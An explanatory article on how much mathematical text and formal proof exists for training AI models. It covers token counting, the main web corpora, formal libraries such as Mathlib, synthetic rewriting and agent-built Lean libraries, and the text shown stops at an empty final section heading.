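# How much mathematical text and formal proof there is for training AI

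## What is mathematical training data, and how is it counted?

Mathematical training data is the material from which AI models learn mathematics. It includes web pages with formulas, research papers, textbooks, problems with worked solutions, and proofs written in special languages that let a computer check them. Large public collections began to appear in 2023. One of the first, OpenWebMath, held 14.7 billion tokens (the units in which a model reads text), and the largest later ones hold more than a hundred billion. The total supply matters because models seem to learn to reason partly by reading mathematics, so a shortage might slow their progress. The total is hard to state because different groups count in different units, and many of them count the same web pages.

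### Tokens, pretraining and epochs

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, each of which is usually a word, part of a word or a single symbol. Most tokenizers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the neighbours that occur together most often, until they have a vocabulary of a chosen size. A common English word becomes one token, while a long number or a rare symbol usually takes several.

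Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token in a corpus, a collection of text assembled for training, from the tokens before it. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose training data is public. One epoch of its pretraining was 5.93 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage of about 100 billion tokens followed, with a larger share of mathematics and programming problems.

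### Why developers collect mathematics separately

Most open mathematical corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Less than 1% of it is mathematics, according to *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025). To train a model on a higher proportion of mathematics, a developer has to find the mathematical pages and then raise their share of the training data. Mathematical corpora made up about 3% of the pretraining mix in *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025). In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a coding model on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from mathematical web pages.

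The other reason is that the programs that strip menus and advertisements from web pages often strip or garble the equations too, and an algebra page is of little use without them. A page may hold its equations as LaTeX (the typesetting language mathematicians use), as MathML (another markup format), as pictures, or as scripts that draw them in the browser. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues went back to the original pages, rendered them with a text-only browser, and had a language model clean up the result and put every formula into LaTeX.

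They then tested the result on a model already trained on 9 trillion tokens. They trained it on 300 billion more, 30% of them mathematics, and varied only the mathematical corpus. With their own corpus, the model solved 44.2% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. With MegaMath-Web, a corpus about twice the size, it solved 31.6%. Their corpus was also filtered for quality, so the gain can't be attributed to better extraction alone, but having more tokens clearly wasn't enough to make MegaMath-Web the better corpus. *OpenWebMath* (2023) had earlier found that models trained on its corpus did better at mathematics than models trained on 20 times as much general text.

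### One small theorem, in words and in Lean

Take a simple fact: if x is a natural number below 2, then x + 3 is below 5. The proof in ordinary words is short. Adding 3 to both sides of an inequality keeps it true, so x + 3 is below 2 + 3, and that is 5. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, print this fact next to its translation into Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs. With a name added to the theorem, the translation looks like this:

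```lean
theorem add_three_lt (x : Nat) (hx : x < 2) : x + 3 < 5 := by
  exact Nat.add_lt_add_right hx 3
```

The first line states the theorem that x + 3 < 5 for any natural number x less than 2, and labels the assumption x < 2 as `hx`. The second line proves it by applying an existing theorem, `Nat.add_lt_add_right`, to `hx` and the number 3. The existing theorem allows the same number to be added to both sides of an inequality. Lean computes automatically that 2 + 3 is 5 and accepts the proof. If the 5 were changed to a 4, Lean would reject the proof, because the claim would be false when x is 1.

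A formal proof is written in a language that lets a program called a proof assistant check every step. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar are proof assistants. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking, so a reader who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without following the argument.

The older theorem in the second line comes from a shared library, where users of formal mathematics keep definitions and finished theorems so that later work can build on them. Before anyone can state a theorem about compact metric spaces, for example, a library has to contain definitions of metrics, topological spaces and compactness, along with the lemmas that connect them. Mathlib is the main community-written library of mathematics in Lean.

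Turning the sentence about x into those two lines is called formalization, or autoformalization when software does it. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the textbook meant. If a translator wrote x < 1 in place of x < 2, the theorem would still be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it would cover less than the original. Rammal and colleagues found worse errors when they had AI agents translate whole textbooks. Some agents gave a difficult object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, which could undermine many of the theorems that depended on it. A count of accepted formal proofs therefore shows how many arguments have been checked, but someone still has to compare the statements with the source.

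### What developers do with the data

Pretraining uses large amounts of mathematics as plain text, and later stages need much less. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on problems with worked solutions, so that it learns to answer a question step by step. Many of those solutions are now synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. Gupta (2026), for example, pretrained a small scientific model on 80 gigabytes of cleaned research papers and afterwards used a 100-megabyte set of worked mathematical problems.

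Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires the developer to supply only problems and a way to check the answers. The model writes its own attempted solutions. An automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, or a proof assistant checks the proof, and the training rewards the model when the check succeeds.

A problem set can be small in tokens and still matter. A hundred thousand problems of a hundred tokens each make 10 million tokens, less than a thousandth of OpenWebMath. Shao and colleagues added no new mathematical text in their reinforcement learning stage, because they reused some of the English problems from fine-tuning. The model's score on MATH still rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and its score on a Chinese test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, even though the reused problems were all in English.

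The method is limited to results that a program can check. A program can easily compare a number with an answer key, but research mathematics usually produces proofs, which are harder to check. Rammal and colleagues suggest that autoformalization could let programs check them. This is one reason developers are so interested in formal proofs, even though there are relatively few of them.

### From gigabytes to tokens

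Someone who knows only the size of a text file can estimate its tokens by division. If S is the size of the cleaned text in bytes and β the average number of bytes in a token, the number of tokens N is

$$N \approx \frac{S}{\beta}$$

For English, *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives β as about 4 bytes per token, which makes a token roughly three quarters of a word. At that rate, 100 gigabytes of clean English is about 25 billion tokens. Gupta uses a range of 3 to 4 gigabytes per billion tokens. These conversions apply only to clean text, because a raw archive of web pages or papers also contains markup, pictures and style files that never reach the model.

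Mathematics breaks the rule in a consistent direction. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran the same samples of text through the tokenizers of three current models and measured the bytes per token:

| Text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| English Wikipedia | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.65 |
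| Program code | 3.47 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Mathematical web pages | 3.28 | 3.63 | 3.57 |

At these rates, a hundred gigabytes of mathematical web text makes between 27 and 31 billion tokens. Digits, brackets, operators and other punctuation raise the count. Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so 1729 becomes four tokens, while MiniMax's groups up to three digits together and produces two. Digits make up 14.9% of Qwen's tokens in the mathematical sample, compared with 4.7% in ordinary English web pages.

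Mathematics research papers show a similar pattern. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) compared 80 models on newly published text and found a median of 3.58 bytes per token for mathematics papers, against 4.60 for news. The median for computer science papers was 4.78, so the low figure isn't common to all technical writing. Gupta's corpus is close to the mathematics figure, with about 200 gigabytes yielding 57 billion tokens, or 3.5 bytes per token.

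A billion tokens of mathematics holds about a quarter less text than a billion tokens of English web pages, so comparing the two by token count makes mathematical corpora look somewhat larger than they are.

### Why the counts mislead

The token count of the same text depends on the tokenizer. Across the 80 models that Tan and colleagues studied, mathematics papers ranged from 3.14 to 3.86 bytes per token, so one model's count of those papers can be 23% higher than another's. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) conclude from a broader comparison that the usual rules of thumb about token length are too simple. The difference is often smaller for published corpora. When Shao and colleagues recounted OpenWebMath with their own tokenizer, they got 13.6 billion tokens instead of 14.7 billion. For Proof-Pile-2, a mixture of web pages, papers and code, they got 51.9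 billion instead of 55 billion.

Some developers avoid tokens for this reason. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes the sources of a Romanian corpus in documents, words, characters and bytes. The K2 Team counts words, which it defines as any text between two spaces. This works well for prose but badly for formulas, because "x+3<5" counts as one word and so does an equation ten times as long if it has no spaces. The web part of MegaMath has about 279 billion tokens but 137 billion words by the K2 Team's count, or about two tokens per word, compared with about 1.3 in ordinary English. Duplicates removed between the two counts may explain some of the gap.

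Overlap between corpora distorts totals far more than the tokenizer does. The published sizes can't simply be added up, because the open corpora mostly come from the same crawl, and newer ones often start from older ones. For Nemotron-CC-Math, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took their list of web addresses directly from OpenWebMath, InfiMM-WebMath, FineMath and MegaMath. FineMath, described in *SmolLM2* (2025), had itself widened its search with websites found in OpenWebMath or InfiMM-WebMath. Adding the 133 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math to the 264 billion of MegaMath-Web would therefore count many pages twice. A search for identical passages might miss these duplicates, because the two groups cleaned the pages differently.

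Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, shrank two mathematical datasets by about a third each when the K2 Team prepared its data. OpenWebMath went from 14.7 billion tokens to 10 billion, and InfiMM-WebMath from a nominal 40 billion to 27 billion.

Training reports also give the number of tokens a model was trained on, which is often much larger than the number of unique tokens in the corpus. In the main run of Shao and colleagues, the 56% share came to 280 billion tokens from a corpus of 120 billion, so the model was trained on the average page 2.3 times. In a smaller experiment, they trained a separate model on each of several corpora for 150 billion tokens, which took a little over one pass through their own corpus, 11 through OpenWebMath and 17 through MathPile, which has only 8.9 billion tokens.

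Repetition of this kind is usually deliberate. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) gave OpenWebMath twice the weight of research papers in the training mix for *Llemma*, although the papers held about twice as many tokens, so a given web page came up roughly four times as often as a given paper. A model can also train on less than its full corpus. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens, before the end of its first epoch. A figure such as "trained on 500 billion tokens" therefore describes the length of a run and is a poor guide to the size of the corpus.

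Users of formal libraries count lines of code, theorems or declarations, a term that covers definitions as well as theorems. Mathlib has about 2.1 million lines and 308,129 declarations, or close to seven lines per declaration. The library that Rammal and colleagues generated from 26 textbooks averages nearly eleven, but the number of lines per statement varies widely between books. The real analysis book took 2,224 lines for 175 statements, or 13 each, while the book on Lie groups took 50,594 lines for 74 statements, or nearly 700 each. Mathlib already covers much of basic analysis, but where it lacks the background for a subject, the translator has to build that background before stating the first theorem, and the line count includes it.

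A line of formal code also has no standard length in tokens. It may be a closing bracket or a long chain of symbols, and a tokenizer made for English is likely to break a name like `Nat.add_lt_add_right` into several pieces. The safe way to count tokens in formal code is to run a tokenizer over the files. Azerbayev and colleagues did this for their code collection with the Llama tokenizer. The collection's code in Agda, another language for formal proofs, came to 35.2 million tokens, about one four-hundredth of OpenWebMath.

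## How much mathematics have people written that models can learn from?

Developers have collected about 130 to 300 billion tokens of mathematics from public web pages. The lower figure comes from strict cleaning and filtering, and the higher one from keeping almost any page that looks mathematical. Research papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, add roughly 10 to 30 billion, depending on which subjects count. Human-written formal proofs are far scarcer. Three of the largest libraries together hold nearly 11 million lines, and Mathlib, one of the three, is probably about 30 million tokens.

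### The main collections

Proof-Pile-2, the largest open mathematical corpus of 2023, had 55 billion tokens. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus of 371.6 billion. The collections overlap so much that those from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. An exception is the corpus from *MathPile* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which consists mostly of research papers.

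| Corpus | Year | Tokens (billions) | Documents (millions) | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 2023 | 14.7 | 6.3 | Common Crawl | Keyword search, then a classifier |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 2023 | 55 | 11.2 | arXiv papers (29), OpenWebMath (15), code (11) | Existing collections plus newly gathered code |
| MathPile | 2023 | 9.5 | 0.9 | Mostly arXiv papers; some textbooks, Wikipedia and forums | Separate cleaning rules for each source |
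| DeepSeekMath corpus (unreleased) | 2024 | 120 | 35.5 | Common Crawl | Repeated retraining of a classifier |
| FineMath-3+ | 2025 | 34 | 21.4 | Common Crawl | Pages scoring at least 3 on a 5-point scale |
| MegaMath | 2025 | 371.6 | 215.1 | Common Crawl (279.0), code (28.1), synthetic (64.5) | Two rounds of extraction and classification |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 2025 | 133.3 | 101.2 | Pages from earlier web corpora | New extraction, then FineMath's scoring |
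| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 2025 | 52.3 | 45.1 | Subset of the above | Pages scoring at least 4 |

MegaMath's 279 billion web tokens count some pages twice, because they include a 15.1-billion-token premium subset that a language model cleaned up from pages already in the main 263.9 billion. The K2 Team later combined MegaMath with deduplicated copies of InfiMM-WebMath and OpenWebMath. The web pages in the combined set came to about 316 billion tokens, or 300 billion without the premium subset, going by the figures in *K2-V2*. Some near-copies probably remain, since the team removed only exact duplicates across the datasets.

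The FineMath figures depend on how its developers defined a good page. *SmolLM2* describes a grader instructed to favour step-by-step reasoning at middle-school and high-school level, so an entirely correct page of research mathematics could score badly. The same grader selected the pages for Nemotron-CC-Math, so its 133 billion tokens may leave out much advanced material.

Developers still train on these corpora. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix with the first and second versions of Nemotron-CC-Math and a newer corpus, UltraData-Math.

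### How OpenWebMath filters the crawl

Common Crawl had more than 200 billion web pages when the *OpenWebMath* team began. Processing all of them in full would have cost too much, so the team put cheap tests first and expensive ones later:

1. A prefilter searches the raw page for signs of mathematics, such as the name of MathJax, a script that draws equations in the browser. If it finds none, it looks for the 100 most popular LaTeX symbols. If that fails too, a classifier called MathScore judges the plain text. Fewer than 1% of pages pass.
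2. An extractor pulls out the text and converts the equations to LaTeX where it can.
3. Further filters remove pages that aren't in English, pages with a low MathScore and pages whose wording looks very unlike known mathematical text. A page with equations needs a MathScore of only 0.17, while a page without any needs 0.8.
4. A deduplication program removes near-copies.
5. People inspect the largest websites and the longest documents, and drop the sites that turn out to be poor or unrelated to mathematics.

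The team labelled pages by whether they contained common LaTeX commands, deleted the LaTeX, and trained the MathScore classifier to predict the label from the remaining words. It can therefore recognise mathematical prose even when the extractor finds no equations.

The team ran the whole process only once, because of the cost, and warned that the prefilter might be too aggressive. They also noticed that when an extractor garbles the equations on a good page, the page looks badly written and a later quality filter can reject it. Within months, DeepSeek had found more than five times as many mathematical pages, although the team had expected its corpus to contain most of those in Common Crawl.

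### Retraining the classifier

Shao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish 500,000 OpenWebMath pages from 500,000 other web pages by their words and short phrases. They ran it over 40 billion deduplicated pages, ranked the results, and kept the top 40 billion tokens.

That first round missed many pages because the examples weren't varied enough. To find others, the team looked for websites where the classifier had picked more than 10% of the pages. People then marked which parts of those sites held mathematics, such as the questions on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. The team added the uncollected pages from those parts to the examples, retrained the classifier and searched again. The collection had grown to 89 billion tokens by the second round and 120 billion by the fourth. The team stopped there because nearly 98% of the fourth round's data was already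 in the third.

The small final gain means that this method had stopped finding new pages, but the web may still have had more mathematics, because a classifier can do well on pages like its training examples and badly on others. Zhou and colleagues' classifier scored above 90% on a standard measure of accuracy for familiar kinds of page, but averaged 81.8% on papers, textbooks, Wikipedia articles and forum posts. Changing the training examples and text preparation raised that average to 98.8%. Their main web corpus has 106.5 million pages, three times DeepSeek's total, although it is limited to English. Looser standards and a longer crawl may explain part of the difference.

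The 150-billion-token runs that Shao and colleagues did on rival corpora show how the collections compare in quality. The models were small, with 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests included grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and Chinese problems (CMATH):

| Training corpus | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
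| OpenWebMath | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath corpus | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

The smaller corpora were repeated many times in these runs, which may have lowered their scores. But the DeepSeek corpus was already ahead of Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, or about one pass through Proof-Pile-2, so repetition can't explain that lead. The gap on the Chinese test is probably due to language, since DeepSeek collected Chinese pages and the other corpora are mostly in English.

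Training on MathPile, which is more than 85% arXiv papers, helped little or not at all. Shao and colleagues therefore tested a second set of papers, with 28 billion tokens from all of arXiv, and also tried a larger model that had already been trained on code. After the larger model was trained on this second set, its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.1%, and its success rate at writing formal proofs in Isabelle fell from 21.7% to 11.9%.

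These results are surprising, but they come from training on papers alone. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tested papers in combination with other data or on larger models, and they still made papers 10% of the training mix for their main model. There is some evidence that mixtures work better. In experiments for *OpenWebMath*, a model trained on equal parts of web pages and ProofPile, an older corpus that includes papers, predicted the text of mathematical problems better than a model trained on either alone. Wang and colleagues reported average gains of up to 5% from training existing models on MathPile. None of these tests included research-level work, where papers seem most likely to help.

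### Getting more from the same pages

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reused the page lists of earlier corpora because a classifier fast enough to process the whole crawl either misses many mathematical pages or includes many irrelevant ones. They re-extracted the 229.5 million pages on those lists. After scoring the pages and removing near-copies, they had 101 million pages containing 133 billion tokens.

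Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' stricter subset can be compared fairly directly with FineMath, since both groups used the same grader and the same cut-off of 4 points. FineMath's developers got about 10 billion tokens, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 5.5 times as many. Almost all of the increase came from a wider pool of pages and better extraction rather than newly written mathematics. The published results don't show how much the wider pool and the better extraction each contributed.

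The increase is very large for some websites. OpenWebMath has about 171,000 pages from Math Help Forum, while Nemotron-CC-Math has 8.5 million, about 50 times as many. Forums often show the same discussion at several addresses, so some of these pages may be near-copies that were not removed.

The new corpus also produced better models. On MATH, the model trained on it scored about ten points more than those trained on FineMath-3+ (34.6%) and OpenWebMath (34.2%). On grade-school problems, its lead over the FineMath-3+ model was only 0.6 points. The biggest gap was on a test of short Python programs, where it scored 43.5% and the FineMath-3+ model scored 29.2%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the programming gap to 4.3 million passages of code that their extraction kept intact.

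MegaMath-Web's greater size couldn't help it much in this comparison, because each run included only 90 billion tokens of mathematics, less than a full pass through either MegaMath-Web or Nemotron-CC-Math.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of extraction alone by training a model of about a billion parameters on mathematical pages from a single crawl. The model averaged 22.0 on five mathematical tests with a standard extractor, which discarded equations in one common format, and 23.8 when they first converted the equations to LaTeX. Preserving equations clearly helps, but the small gain suggests that cleaning and selection also matter a lot.

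The measured amount of mathematics on the web depends partly on the software used to extract it. MegaMath-Web and Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ have nearly the same number of pages, but MegaMath-Web has about 2,500 tokens per page and Nemotron-CC-Math about 1,300. The two datasets don't contain all the same pages, but menus, repeated headers and other clutter probably account for some of the difference. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that a refined version of MegaMath-Web came to about 176 billion tokens, a third less than the original, though a different tokenizer may explain part of the drop. Better extraction can raise the count by recovering pages that filters would have rejected, or lower it by removing clutter.

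### Human-written formal proofs

Formal libraries are easier to measure because their files are public and mostly in one place. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The Archive of Formal Proofs, which holds proofs in Isabelle, had 4.8 million lines, and the Mizar Mathematical Library had 3.7 million. About half of the Archive's articles are about particular algorithms, so Mizar's library may contain more mathematics proper. Rocq's Mathematical Components library had 150,000 lines.

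Mathlib, which began in 2017, is growing quickly. It passed 2 million lines on October 28, 2025, according to van Doorn's (2025) post *2 million*. By May 2026 it had more than 2.2 million, according to *Lean*, a talk by the language's chief architect (de Moura, 2026). It grew by roughly 30,000 lines a month between those dates. However, another user replying to van Doorn's post ran two line-counting programs on the library's main folders and found that only about 1.25 million of 1.93 million lines were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines.

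Published counts of the theorems in Mathlib differ. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, while de Moura gives more than 270,000 theorems. Much of the gap is probably because the page's counts are older. The page is undated, but it lists 588 contributors, while de Moura gives more than 750.

People also count theorems in different ways. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, planned to compare libraries by counting the words "theorem" and "lemma" in their source files, and got different numbers from the website's. The website counts theorems after Lean has processed the files, which includes some that Lean generates. For example, an author who proves a fact about multiplication can add a tag that makes Lean generate the matching fact about addition. The website then counts two theorems where a search of the source finds one.

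A search for the word "theorem" would also miss instances, which tell Lean that an object has a certain structure, for example that the product of two groups is a group. Many instances are really proofs, and one is roughly the Heine–Borel theorem, a standard result in analysis.

Token counts for formal mathematics can also be misleading. In 2023 Azerbayev and colleagues counted 1,090 million tokens of Isabelle, 286 million of Lean and 282 million of Coq (the old name of Rocq). The Isabelle and Lean figures are much larger than the libraries' own text because the team also recorded the proof state (the current assumptions and what remains to prove) before each step, so the same assumptions can appear ten times in a ten-step proof.

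Mathlib's own text can be estimated from its line count. Suppose that the share of blank lines hasn't changed since late 2025, that the average non-blank line takes 50 bytes, and that a token of Lean covers 3 bytes. The 2.2 million lines then include about 1.8 million non-blank ones, which gives

$$N \approx \frac{1.8 \times 10^6 \times 50}{3} = 30 \text{ million tokens}$$

The line length and bytes per token are guesses, but even with 75 bytes per line and 2 bytes per token, the total would be under 70 million tokens. At 30 million tokens, Mathlib is about one five-hundredth the size of OpenWebMath. These figures leave out the Lean libraries that AI systems wrote in 2026.

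### What the open counts miss

Some private corpora are larger than any open one. Zhou and colleagues put the corpus behind Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models from Alibaba, at 1 trillion tokens, nearly three times the size of MegaMath. A corpus that large may well include a lot of synthetic text, but outsiders can't check. The leading developers now disclose little about their training data, a practice *K2-V2* criticizes. Open corpora also miss much of what people write in other languages, since OpenWebMath and MegaMath keep only English pages.

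Books are mostly missing too. Wang and colleagues searched by hand for free textbooks and found 38 for schools and 369 for colleges, along with 467 sets of lecture notes. The K2 Team counts only 42 million tokens in the textbook part of MathPile, even with thousands of synthetic texts added. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a larger set of 364,631 training examples from textbooks, with 171 million tokens, or about 1% of the size of OpenWebMath. Most textbooks are under copyright, so an open corpus is unlikely ever to include them.

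New papers add to the supply every month. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to its post *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). It received 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026). If October's submissions were as long as the papers in MathPile, which average about 24,000 tokens each, they would total about a billion tokens, but only some of those submissions are in mathematics.

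Not all of the new text is written by people, either. arXiv's moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and from October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling this a stopgap in response to AI. A rising number of papers is therefore no longer good evidence that people are writing more mathematics.

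## How is synthetic mathematics made, and how much does it add?

AI models now write a large share of the mathematics available for training. Some open corpora contain tens of billions of tokens of web pages rewritten by AI models. In 2026, AI agents wrote about 73 million lines of Lean across four projects, roughly 33 times the size of Mathlib. Most of this material restates mathematics that people had already published. It may still help training, because a model can learn from a clearer explanation or a checked proof of an old result.

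### Rewriting web pages

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing pages in forms that are easier to learn from. *UltraData-Math* (2026) describes a corpus in English and Chinese, on which its developers trained their MiniCPM models. They built it in three tiers:

1. Software extracts and cleans mathematical pages from sources such as Common Crawl, which leaves 170.5 billion tokens.
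2. A classifier trained on a large model's grades keeps 33.7 billion of those tokens, mostly pages with worked solutions, explanations of concepts or advanced discussion.
3. Models rewrite documents as questions with worked answers, as conversations between a teacher and a student, or in another style, such as that of a rigorous textbook or a popular article. They also write textbook sections on chosen topics. This tier has 88 billion tokens.

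Suppose a page states that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A model could turn it into an exercise with a solution, a conversation in which a student tries n = 3, and a textbook passage with a full proof. The corpus would then have four documents about the same fact, including the original page.

The developers advertise more than 290 billion tokens, the sum of the three tiers. But every page in the second tier is also in the first, so the web text comes to only 170.5 billion. The 88 billion rewritten tokens are new wording, much of it for mathematics already in the corpus. A rewriting model can fill in steps the original page left out, but it takes those steps from what it learned in its own training. The same caution applies to MegaMath's 64.5 billion synthetic tokens.

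Rewording seems to help. The developers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens, 30% of them mathematics. With UltraData-Math it solved 37.0% of MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems, 3.6 points more than with Nemotron-CC-Math-4+. On grade-school problems the gain was 3.3 points. Each run used about 30 billion tokens of mathematics, so the gain came from the kind of text, not the size of the corpus. Some of it may be practice with the format, since the tests also consist of questions that need worked answers.

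### Learning from checked attempts

Expert iteration is a loop in which a model attempts problems, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the model trains on them. OpenAI worked on an early version for Lean, using statements of increasing difficulty. To get enough statements, developers now usually start with autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into formal language.

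In an invented example, a team has 100 problems in English, one of which asks for a proof that n² > n for every whole number n above 1. A translation model writes three Lean versions of each problem, and 240 of the 300 are valid Lean. One version of the n² problem leaves out "above 1", which makes it false because 1² is not greater than 1.

- **Round 1.** The prover tries to prove or disprove all 240 statements. Lean accepts 60 proofs and 30 disproofs, including one of the faulty n² statement. The team trains the prover on these 90 and throws the failed attempts away.
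- **Round 2.** The improved prover tries the remaining 150 statements and settles 45 of them. The team trains it again, now on 135 checked results.

The team started with no formal proofs of these problems and now has 135 proofs and disproofs, including some the original prover couldn't have found. These proofs and disproofs cover only 100 problems, however, and 105 statements remain unsettled. Each further round will add less than the last unless the team brings in new problems.

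AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, used a similar loop on a far larger scale. It updated its model continuously instead of in rounds, and it searched for each proof step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for each stage. The model first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, repeated roughly 50 times. It then learned from 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, only about 5 million tokens. For the main stage, a translation model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.

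Many of those statements were mistranslations. Experts judged that the translator got 60% of a sample of International Mathematical Olympiad problems right, and only a third of the combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues kept the bad translations because a mistranslated statement can still be proved or disproved. Translation took about 100,000 days of processor time, more than the 80,000 days used for reinforcement learning.

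AlphaProof's success on unseen problems rose steadily during the main stage of training, which is good evidence that a model can improve by training on proofs it found itself. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. For the hardest problems, it also generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each and trained on those. This raised its score on past Olympiad problems to 58.3%, from 43.7% with a long search alone. But it also used about a thousand times as much computing per problem, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

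*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expanded a smaller supply of known problems by varying them before training. The team started with about 800,000 examples that Lean had checked. For each one, a model wrote five new statements: a simpler version, a more general version, a lemma that might help, a step from the proof, and the same claim in another form. Their prover then wrote one proof for each new statement. Running Lean on all of these proofs would have taken too much computation, so the team checked only that each proof referred to the right statement. Together with some checked proofs from an earlier stage, this gave about 2 million training examples. When the team ran Lean on 2,000 randomly chosen new proofs, 87.8% passed.

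The smaller of Leang and colleagues' two main models has 4 billion parameters. It solved 86.1% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, while a model 167 times its size solved 82.4%. That comparison covers the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the variants contributed. These models are also well behind the best. The larger one solved 93 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench, and *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that several systems have now solved all of them.

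### Translating whole books and proofs

In 2026 developers moved from formalizing single problems to formalizing entire books. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 479 textbook pages into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) then used 30,000 agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week.

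Meta's Atlas, the library that Rammal and colleagues generated from 26 textbooks, shows how such a team of agents works:

1. A planning agent reads the book and makes a graph of tasks, in which each theorem waits for the definitions it depends on.
2. Worker agents each take one statement, translate it and try to prove it in their own copy of the code.
3. Reviewer agents inspect the result. If they approve it and the library still compiles, the system merges it.
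4. Other agents compare the library with the book and create new tasks for whatever is missing or wrong.

The agents completed 2,855 of the 4,007 statements in the books, or 71.3%. The team stopped work on each book once completing another statement became very expensive.

Much larger projects followed within months. In August, agents running a research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Its *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* puts the total at about 10.5 million lines without boilerplate, or routine generated code.

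In October the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in one published argument and had to prove that part differently. A week later Axiom released a translation of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages.

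| Library | Date (2026) | Lines (millions) | Size relative to Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | May | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August | 13 | 6 |
| Finite simple groups | October | 43.1 | 20 |
| Stacks Project | November | 16 | 7 |
| Total | | 72.6 | 33 |

The total is also nearly seven times the combined size of Mathlib, the Archive of Formal Proofs and the Mizar library. It excludes smaller projects, such as the 994,000-line project that *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes, which also works towards the classification of finite simple groups.

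The comparison with Mathlib overstates how much mathematics the new libraries contain. The finite groups proof has about 21 lines per declaration, three times as many as Mathlib. Some of the mathematics must also appear more than once, because Rammal and colleagues' agents translated each textbook separately, and both the Fermat proof and the Stacks Project use a lot of algebraic geometry. Agents also copy code within a single project. When a researcher used agents to finish a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, the agents added 592,000 lines in 12 days, but Asher and colleagues estimate that at most 288,000 were new.

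### Tokens spent and tokens produced

If the new lines are about as long as Mathlib's, all four libraries together have roughly a billion tokens, a fifteenth of OpenWebMath. Longer lines or shorter tokens could double that count. The libraries have therefore greatly increased the supply of formal proof but added very little to mathematical text as a whole.

The agents processed far more tokens than their finished work contains. Rammal and colleagues report that Atlas consumed 183 billion tokens, but the finished code probably contains about 8 million, less than one for every 20,000 consumed. The Fermat project used about 6 billion output tokens to produce a proof of perhaps 180 million tokens. The two totals for tokens used aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted only what the agents wrote, while the Atlas total probably includes everything they read, much of it repeatedly. Neither total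 measures how much new training data the project produced.

### What a checked proof can still get wrong

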